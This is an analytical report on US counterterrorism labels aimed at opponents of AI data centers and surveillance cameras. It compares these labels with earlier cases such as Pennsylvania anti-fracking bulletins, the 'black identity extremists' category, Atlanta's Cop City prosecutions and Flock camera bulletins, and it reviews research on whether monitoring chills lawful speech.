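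The counterterrorism strategy does not mention right-wing extremists, according to The Intercept's *How Trump's New Counterterrorism Strategy Puts You at Risk* (2026). An anarchist who burned a data center would therefore fall under a top national priority because of his ideology, while a white supremacist who did the same might not. The strategy also leaves out the white supremacists in Michigan and Texas who have campaigned against data centers. The category "anti-tech violent extremism" would at least cover both arsonists.

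No published document connects NSPM-7 or the strategy to the New York label. The closest link is indirect, through Neville Roy Singham, an American technology entrepreneur in Shanghai who funds left-wing groups. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, recalls that a homeland security official told him in 2025 that the government was scrutinizing Singham under NSPM-7. In June 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Singham's network was spreading opposition to data centers on China's behalf. Even if both accounts are right, they do not show that agents are investigating Singham for stirring up hostility to AI.

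Cotton's request relied on the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which NSPM-7 also directs the task forces to enforce. That law requires people to register if they do political work at the direction or request of a foreign government or other foreign principal. In September 2026 the Justice Department warned that the duty could extend to public activity, including demonstrations, that furthers a foreign power's goals. Days earlier, President Trump had written that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and that only China was happy about it. Klippenstein concludes that the warning was aimed at opponents of AI. The timing makes this plausible, but he acknowledges that the warning identified no specific protests. The law would not require an Indiana resident who opposes a data center for her own reasons to register, even if Chinese officials welcomed her opposition.

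### Congress, the critics and the government's defense

Three Democratic members of the House, Delia Ramirez, Jim McGovern and Ayanna Pressley, have opened an inquiry into NSPM-7, according to Talking Points Memo. Robert Garcia, the senior Democrat on the Oversight Committee, separately asked for records on undercover agents who watched left-wing protesters in Minneapolis. All four were in the minority party at the time, so they could not force the administration to answer.

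The Minneapolis surveillance concerned immigration enforcement, but it shows what agencies are willing to do under their present powers. Agents from Homeland Security Investigations, which is part of DHS and so not governed by the FBI's three levels, joined a protest group and attended its meetings. DHS also subpoenaed a labor union's financial records. Prosecutors defended the infiltration in court as "a standard law enforcement practice" and said that the subpoenas were meant to find out who had paid for blockades. That argument is reasonable if agents already had evidence of a crime when they joined, but it would be weak for a group that only attends zoning hearings.

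On 25 September 2026, the first anniversary of NSPM-7, the civil liberties group Defending Rights and Dissent sent every member of Congress a 19-page report. In it, Chip Gibbons argues that the memorandum is dangerous mainly because the FBI already had the powers it needed, according to Common Dreams. Agents can open an assessment without a factual basis and send an informant into a group, and the memorandum now identifies which beliefs to look for. Gibbons also cites a George W. Bush-era opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which he reads as allowing the FBI to monitor protected speech as long as it says it is looking for unlawful activity.

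He is right about what agents may do. GAO's audit confirms that they need no particular facts for an assessment and may use informants in one. His prediction about what they will do is weaker, because a field office has limited staff and most tips have nothing to do with politics. However, the administration's statements lend it support. In July 2026 Stephen Miller, the president's homeland security adviser, said NSPM-7 would let the government "disrupt, identify, defund, de-bank, arrest, prosecute" what he called political terrorists. A month earlier, the federal prosecutor in Minnesota had cited NSPM-7 when he announced charges against 15 organizers of protests against immigration enforcement.

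The government says that it is targeting violence and that the accusation of partisanship is backwards. Sebastian Gorka, the White House official behind the counterterrorism strategy, said the administration would not let anyone use counterterrorism powers "as political weapons." When ProPublica asked about criticism of the strategy, the White House referred it to Gorka's public statements. His assurance is harder to accept because the strategy does not cover right-wing extremists. They killed 112 people in the United States over a decade, compared with 13 killed by left-wing attackers, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by *The Intercept*.

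A lawyer who spent ten years as the Justice Department's counsel for domestic terrorism writes in Lawfare that the system more or less worked because of limits such as the Attorney General's guidelines, the FBI's operations guide and the Privacy Act. The lawyer left after losing confidence that the government still distinguished belief from violence. This is one person's judgment, but it matters because many of these limits depend on officials choosing to follow them.

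### The push to make AI critical infrastructure

A separate proposal could affect opponents of data centers more directly than NSPM-7 has. The federal government recognizes 16 sectors as critical infrastructure, including energy, water and communications. In *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls on the president to add AI. The new sector would cover AI models, the data centers that run them, specialized chips and the systems that deliver AI services to customers.

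The law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, has proposed a four-part test for new sectors: the sector's parts serve a common function, its disruption would be debilitating, existing rules fail to manage its risks, and government coordination would help.

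ARI argues that AI meets this test. Hospitals, banks, power companies and the military increasingly depend on AI, and most of it comes from a few models, so one compromised model could cause failures in many places at once. The equipment is also vulnerable to physical attack. A single armed attacker can damage some electrical substations, and most AI data centers have only short-term backup power. In March 2026, Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) adds that no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on a data center.

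These reasons are serious and have little to do with protesters. ARI's main examples are poisoned training data, stolen models, sabotaged supply chains and foreign hackers. Its argument about substations also applies to local arsonists, but the remedy for arson is better fencing and spare transformers.

Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, lists the practical benefits of the designation as help with responding to attacks, cybersecurity software and real-time threat intelligence, often free of charge. The threat intelligence worries critics. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that industry groups have spent months pushing for the designation. His unnamed sources say it would largely serve to increase surveillance of individual critics of AI.

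Boguslaw's sources may know things that the public proposals omit, but the word "largely" is hard to reconcile with ARI's reasons. The designation would not change the facts the FBI needs for an investigation, and CISA cannot arrest anyone. AI companies already watch for threats from activists and others. The smaller but more likely risk is that a formal channel would make it easier for them to pass on what they find, and that officials would have a stronger reason to read it.

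Two existing laws would make this matter more. A formal designation would largely settle that wrecking an empty server hall can count as terrorism under the Homeland Security Act. Under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, some security information that companies voluntarily give DHS is exempt from public records requests. If a data center's owner submitted a report about local campaigners as security information, the campaigners might never be able to see it.

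Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told Johnson that he expects the government to cover at least the most advanced models eventually, perhaps through an existing sector such as information technology. He also predicts that agencies will fight over who takes the lead. If the president designates AI, the order could exclude reports about lawful protest from the information that companies share. This would barely reduce the companies' security, because none of the attacks that ARI describes begins with lawful protest.

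## How similar categories have treated earlier protest movements

American agencies have often described protest movements in counterterrorism terms, and several of these cases happened long enough ago for their consequences to be visible. The best-known cases probably overrepresent failures, because a bulletin that helps police catch an arsonist rarely attracts as much publicity as a scandal.

### Gas drilling in Pennsylvania, 2010

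Pennsylvania had a dispute much like the one over data centers when energy companies began drilling for gas there by hydraulic fracturing, or fracking. Residents worried about their water and complained at public meetings. At the time, the state's homeland security office was paying a private contractor, the Institute of Terrorism Research and Response, about $100,000 for regular bulletins on threats to infrastructure. The contractor had no formal category for opponents of drilling, but its bulletins, which were meant to warn of terrorism, included meetings about drilling, a screening of the documentary *Gasland*, and a gay pride festival.

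The office sent the bulletins to gas companies as well as police. Its director, James Powers, wrote in an email that he wanted to support the companies without helping groups that were "fomenting dissent" against them. He had mistaken the recipient for a supporter of the industry, and the email soon became public. The Intercept recalled in its report on the Philadelphia bulletin that Governor Ed Rendell apologized for the contract. Rendell also ended it, and Powers resigned within weeks.

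The agency had a very weak case, since a film screening is not evidence that anyone is planning a crime. The affair ended quickly because one governor controlled the contract and had to explain an embarrassing email. The effect on trust lasted longer, and Karen Feridun of Pennsylvania Data Center Resistance still cites police spying on the anti-fracking movement.

### "Black identity extremists," 2017 to 2019

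When FBI analysts introduced the term "black identity extremists" in August 2017, they had much stronger evidence of violence than there is for "anti-tech violent extremism". They judged that perceptions of police brutality against African Americans had very likely led to an increase in planned, deadly attacks on police, and cited six attacks since 2014. In July 2016 a gunman had killed five police officers in Dallas, and ten days later another had killed three in Baton Rouge. The two attacks on supporters of AI in April 2026 injured nobody.

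The attackers did not belong to a common movement, and nobody called himself a black identity extremist. The Baton Rouge gunman had declared himself a sovereign citizen, a type of extremist for whom the FBI already had a category. The new label added a grievance that tens of millions of peaceful Americans share, that the police mistreat Black people. It also lacked the word "violent," so an officer who saw only the label could easily think it covered anyone with strong views on race and policing.

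The activist Rakem Balogun became the best-known person associated with the label. The FBI arrested him in Dallas in December 2017 on a charge of illegal gun possession, and he spent five months in jail before a judge dismissed the indictment because his earlier conviction did not bar him from owning guns. His supporters called him the first person prosecuted under the new category. An agent testified that the FBI began watching him after seeing a video of a 2015 rally, two years before the category existed, so the label cannot explain why the FBI noticed him, though it may have made his case a higher priority. Balogun had also praised the Dallas gunman online, which gave agents a better reason for concern than his politics.

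Members of the Congressional Black Caucus objected to the term soon after it became public. The FBI officially dropped it in 2019 after public criticism, according to The Nation's *How Homeland Security Blurs Jurisdictions*.

Critics got the FBI to drop the category's offensive name, but the FBI kept the category as part of a broader one that also covers white supremacists. The new label told the public less about what the FBI was counting, and several Democratic senators complained that the merger made it harder to see how much of the violence came from white supremacists.

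### The Atlanta police training center, 2021 to 2025

Some opponents of a police training center near Atlanta, which they called "Cop City," carried out a campaign of sabotage. The city approved the $90 million project in September 2021, and protesters camped in the forest where it was to be built. DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis counted 29 related incidents nationwide between May 2021 and July 2022. Its report of 3 January 2023, reproduced in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *DHS's Politicized Targeting of Activists in Atlanta, Georgia* (2023), lists 13 cases of property damage, five arsons and two assaults, among other tactics. In three more cases someone spiked trees, which can badly injure a worker whose saw hits the metal.

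The analysts used two existing categories for these attackers, one for anarchist extremists and one for animal rights or environmental extremists, instead of creating a new one. They left nine of the 29 incidents without an ideology because nobody had stated one. In a civil liberties notice, the analysts tell officers to presume that people who repeat violent extremists' opinions are exercising their First Amendment rights, unless specific facts show that they are acting under an extremist's direction.

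That notice comes near the end. On the first page, the analysts describe "anti-law enforcement sentiment" and criticism of environmental damage as "DVE [domestic violent extremist] narratives." An officer who read only that page could conclude that a person worried about losing a forest was repeating terrorist propaganda.

The evidence from outside Georgia was much weaker than that from Atlanta. DHS listed 14 incidents in ten other states and judged that the Atlanta attacks were "likely inspiring" people there to "mobilize to violence." Civil liberties groups traced eight of the incidents, and all eight were vandalism. DHS's chart used a picture of a bomb to mark an incident in Philadelphia in which, according to the climate news outlet Drilled, activists jammed cash machines with superglue and pieces of plastic card.

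Putting superglue in a cash machine poses little threat to life or critical infrastructure, so it would not meet DHS's statutory definition of terrorism. But the report's definition of a domestic violent extremist (DVE) requires only "unlawful acts of force or violence." It omits the condition of danger to human life that the FBI and DHS had included in their joint definition three months earlier. An analyst can therefore classify breaking a bank window under a category that DHS treats as a synonym for terrorism.

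Georgia police then wrote in arrest affidavits that DHS had classified the Defend the Atlanta Forest movement as domestic violent extremists. DHS denied having classified it. Just Security, a legal publication, calls the denial "hypertechnical," because the government never formally designates domestic groups but DHS had repeatedly described activists in this way. DHS was right that its January report applied the term only to people it suspected of crimes, but it had given police a phrase they could easily extend to everyone in the forest.

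Other DHS material made this easier. The Legal Defense Fund (2023) found that the department's cybersecurity agency had circulated a report calling the opponents "militants" in a "violent far-left occupation," the same wording the conservative activist Andy Ngo had used.

Georgia charged more than 40 people with domestic terrorism under state law. In August 2023 it also indicted 61 people for racketeering. According to the civil liberties groups, the state based its cases partly on people handing out flyers, buying food and raising money for bail. The affidavits show that officers used DHS's reports to justify the charges, but not that officers would have acted differently without the reports. Georgia's officials had many reasons of their own to want the protests to end.

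In September 2025 a judge said he would dismiss the racketeering charges against all 61 defendants because the state's attorney general had not obtained the governor's permission to bring them. The ruling was procedural and did not settle whether the evidence was sound. By then the defendants had been under indictment for two years, and the training center had opened.

The main objection in the case was a letter to Congress, though accounts sometimes mention objections from Congress. In December 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Brennan Center, the Center for Constitutional Rights and the Legal Defense Fund asked the leaders of four committees to investigate DHS. The groups wanted DHS to stop treating support for the movement as a sign of violent extremism. The letter mentions that Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, and Representative Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had criticized or investigated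 the DHS office involved, though over other matters.

DHS could reply that its basic warning was sound. People had burned vehicles and attacked workers, and in March 2023, two months after the report, a group destroyed construction equipment at the site. A contractor in Alabama whose windows had already been broken would have wanted to know that other contractors were targets. But DHS could have given the same warning without calling anyone's opinion of the police an extremist narrative.

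### License-plate cameras, 2026

The bulletins about Flock Safety's cameras are the closest precedent because they also concern hostility to a technology. Fortune (2026) reported in August that residents of 36 states had vandalized or destroyed license-plate cameras. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *WA Flock cameras targeted as online 'Deflock' movement spreads*, police in Washington state arrested four juveniles for firing fireworks at a camera, and someone in Yakima cut down another. The Yakima camera would cost about $2,000 to repair or replace. Online videos promoted Halloween as a good night to destroy more cameras.

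The DeFlock project, which maps the cameras, says it has never called for vandalism. Its founder, Will Freeman, told 404 Media that accounts outside his control had used the project's name. But a map of cameras can help vandals as well as voters. Analysts in Colorado wrote that people were using DeFlock's app to find cameras and destroy them, and the Washington Examiner's *Leftist vandals bent on destroying Flock cameras that pose 'danger for radicals'* describes anarchist posts that referred readers to open-source maps. Police have a legitimate interest in how vandals choose their targets, even if DeFlock has done nothing wrong.

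The North Florida Fusion eXchange went further in a bulletin of 28 July. Its analysts listed seven cases of people damaging or removing cameras in Florida, and 11 Florida cities that had signed up for DeFlock's national week of action, a series of public meetings, marches and information sessions. None of the passages that 404 Media quotes connects the seven cases to the 11 cities. The analysts could have checked whether vandals had struck in those cities, or whether damage tended to rise around DeFlock events. The list would have helped officers protect cameras if damage did rise around the events, but otherwise it only recorded planned, lawful political activity.

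In a July document, analysts at a fusion center in Orange County, California, found "no specific and credible threats" to city council meetings about Flock, according to *Cops Warned to Look for 'Suspicious Behavior' From People Opposing Flock* (Koebler, 2026). They still wrote that extremists might see such meetings as a "desirable target" and told police to look for loitering, "excessive clothing" and "unusual questions." The possible risks to public safety they listed included a large turnout, the presence of journalists and people posting videos of the meeting.

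Much of this is ordinary event planning. A city needs to know if 300 people are coming to a room that holds 80, and the analysts mentioned parking as well as extremists. They also acknowledged that no public information indicated extremist involvement. The trouble comes from discussing event planning and extremism together. It makes sense to watch for "unusual questions" at the gate of a chemical plant, but they are a normal part of council meetings, where people go to ask questions.

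Other analysts wrote about people who monitor the police. Massachusetts analysts reported on SparrowMap, a website that uses volunteers' cameras to track police vehicles, but said they had no indication that anyone in the state meant to use it for crime. Reason's *Homeland Security is monitoring activists building anti-flock tech* (2026) says the site is legal. In a December 2025 email, the FBI (2025) forwarded a Houston-area bulletin about a website that publishes logs of officers' Flock searches. The sender called the site a "significant officer safety risk" because it could reveal an officer's work schedule. The worry is plausible, but 404 Media's *Police Told to Be 'as Vague as Permissible'* found that the bulletin offered no evidence for its suggestion that people might use the site to retaliate against police.

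More than a decade ago, Virginia analysts warned about "malicious activists" who might interfere with police surveillance of cell phones. One of their sources was a post on the civil liberties blog Privacy SOS. Reddit users had discussed the post, and some of their comments apparently worried the analysts. *Virginia Fusion Center bulletin about 'malicious activists' interfering with stingray surveillance*, also on Privacy SOS, describes the episode.

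Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, has been blunter than the analysts, calling DeFlock "terroristic" and comparing it to antifa, according to Inkstick's *Inside the Fight Against the Growing US Surveillance State*. Vandals had repeatedly damaged the cameras of a police chief in Washington state, but the chief said that if critics persuaded officials to turn them off, "that's totally okay."

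### Whether "anti-surveillance extremism" is in use

Daniel Boguslaw told Hedges that he is seeing the term "anti-surveillance extremism," but this remains unconfirmed because he named no document that uses it. The phrase does not appear in the passages he quoted in Reason from the Massachusetts report, or in those 404 Media quoted from the Flock bulletins. In August, on the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Flock Off!* podcast, Boguslaw grouped opponents of Flock and of data centers under "anti-technology extremism" and mentioned no separate label.

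He may have found the newer term after that podcast, since the Hedges interview came later and he reads documents that nobody else has published. An analyst could also easily coin the phrase. In any case, the Flock bulletins show that analysts can put lawful meetings in a threat document without a special label.

### Whether monitoring deters lawful speech

Critics of all these documents argue that monitoring frightens people into silence. Researchers have found some evidence of this, but they have mostly studied internet users rather than people who attend zoning hearings.

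Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, used the June 2013 revelations of mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) as a natural experiment. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), he tracked views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles over 32 months, choosing the subjects from keywords that DHS used to monitor social media. Views dropped suddenly after the news broke, by roughly 20 to 30 percent depending on the measure, and other groups of articles did not show the same pattern. The study has the strength of measuring what people did, but interest in terrorism changes with the news, and reading an encyclopedia is different from speaking in public.

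In an experiment for *Under Surveillance* (2016), communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes and asked whether they would comment on it or share it. Some of them had first read a reminder that the NSA might be monitoring their activity. The reminder mainly affected people who thought surveillance was justified, making them less willing to speak when they believed that most others disagreed with them.

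Estimated effects are larger in surveys. When Penney asked about 1,200 American internet users how they would react to government monitoring, around six in ten said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online. This probably overstates the effect, because people are poor at predicting their own behavior and the question was leading. Amory Starr and colleagues (2008) studied protest more directly by interviewing members of about 70 social justice organizations. Many said their organizations had lost members and spent time on security instead of campaigning. Their accounts are detailed, but without a comparison group it is hard to know how much of the decline surveillance caused.

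Stoycheff's result suggests that opponents of data centers may be harder to silence than most protesters, because they are often in the majority where they live. People who fear human extinction from AI could be easier to silence, because their neighbors may find that view odd. Researchers could test this by measuring how the number of speakers at hearings around Philadelphia changed after the bulletin became public, and comparing that with the change in similar places elsewhere.

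Monitoring can also do harm without silencing anyone. The Austin Chronicle's *Local Activists Call Out Police and Find Themselves Flagged as Threats* (2020) describes an activist who appeared in fusion center documents and feared that officers he met later would "immediately treat me differently." Ludwig's *What DeFlock?* (2026) reports that police in Kansas used license-plate cameras to track a man after he wrote an op-ed criticizing such cameras. EFF, a digital rights group, analyzed ten months of searches on Flock's license-plate camera network and found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of protest-related searches.

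### How far the comparison with data centers goes

The Pennsylvania case is the most similar in its politics. Residents were fighting over land and water, companies had money at stake, and the analysts treated public meetings as threat information. But nobody had shot at a Pennsylvania official's house over gas drilling, so an analyst writing about data centers after April 2026 has a much better reason to mention a hearing than the contractor had in 2010.

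As with data centers, the dispute in Atlanta was over a building project, but opponents there sabotaged one site for months and often claimed responsibility. No one has reported a comparable campaign against an American data center. In 2023, DHS analysts predicted that the Atlanta attacks would likely inspire similar campaigns at other construction projects. They cited an older campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, an animal-testing company, in which activists also targeted the firms that did business with it. Data center builders have many contractors and lenders who could be targeted the same way.

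The Flock figures are also weak evidence that anyone will attack a data center, even if the people who cut down hundreds of cameras dislike both technologies. Cameras on roadside poles are cheap, unguarded and easy to destroy, so the count can include vandalism by bored teenagers, whereas data centers have fences and guards.

Agencies were responding to real crimes when they warned about Black extremists, the Atlanta forest and Flock cameras, but in each case the crimes justified a narrower document than the agency wrote. The FBI could have warned police about ambushes without naming a racial identity, and the Florida analysts could have listed the damaged cameras and left out the 11 cities.

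Correcting a mistake may be harder this time. Rendell could cancel a contract, and the FBI's leaders could retire their own term, but no single official can recall the bulletins that fusion centers have already shared with one another. The New York police could stop writing about "anti-tech violent extremist activity", but they do not control what analysts in Philadelphia or Florida write.
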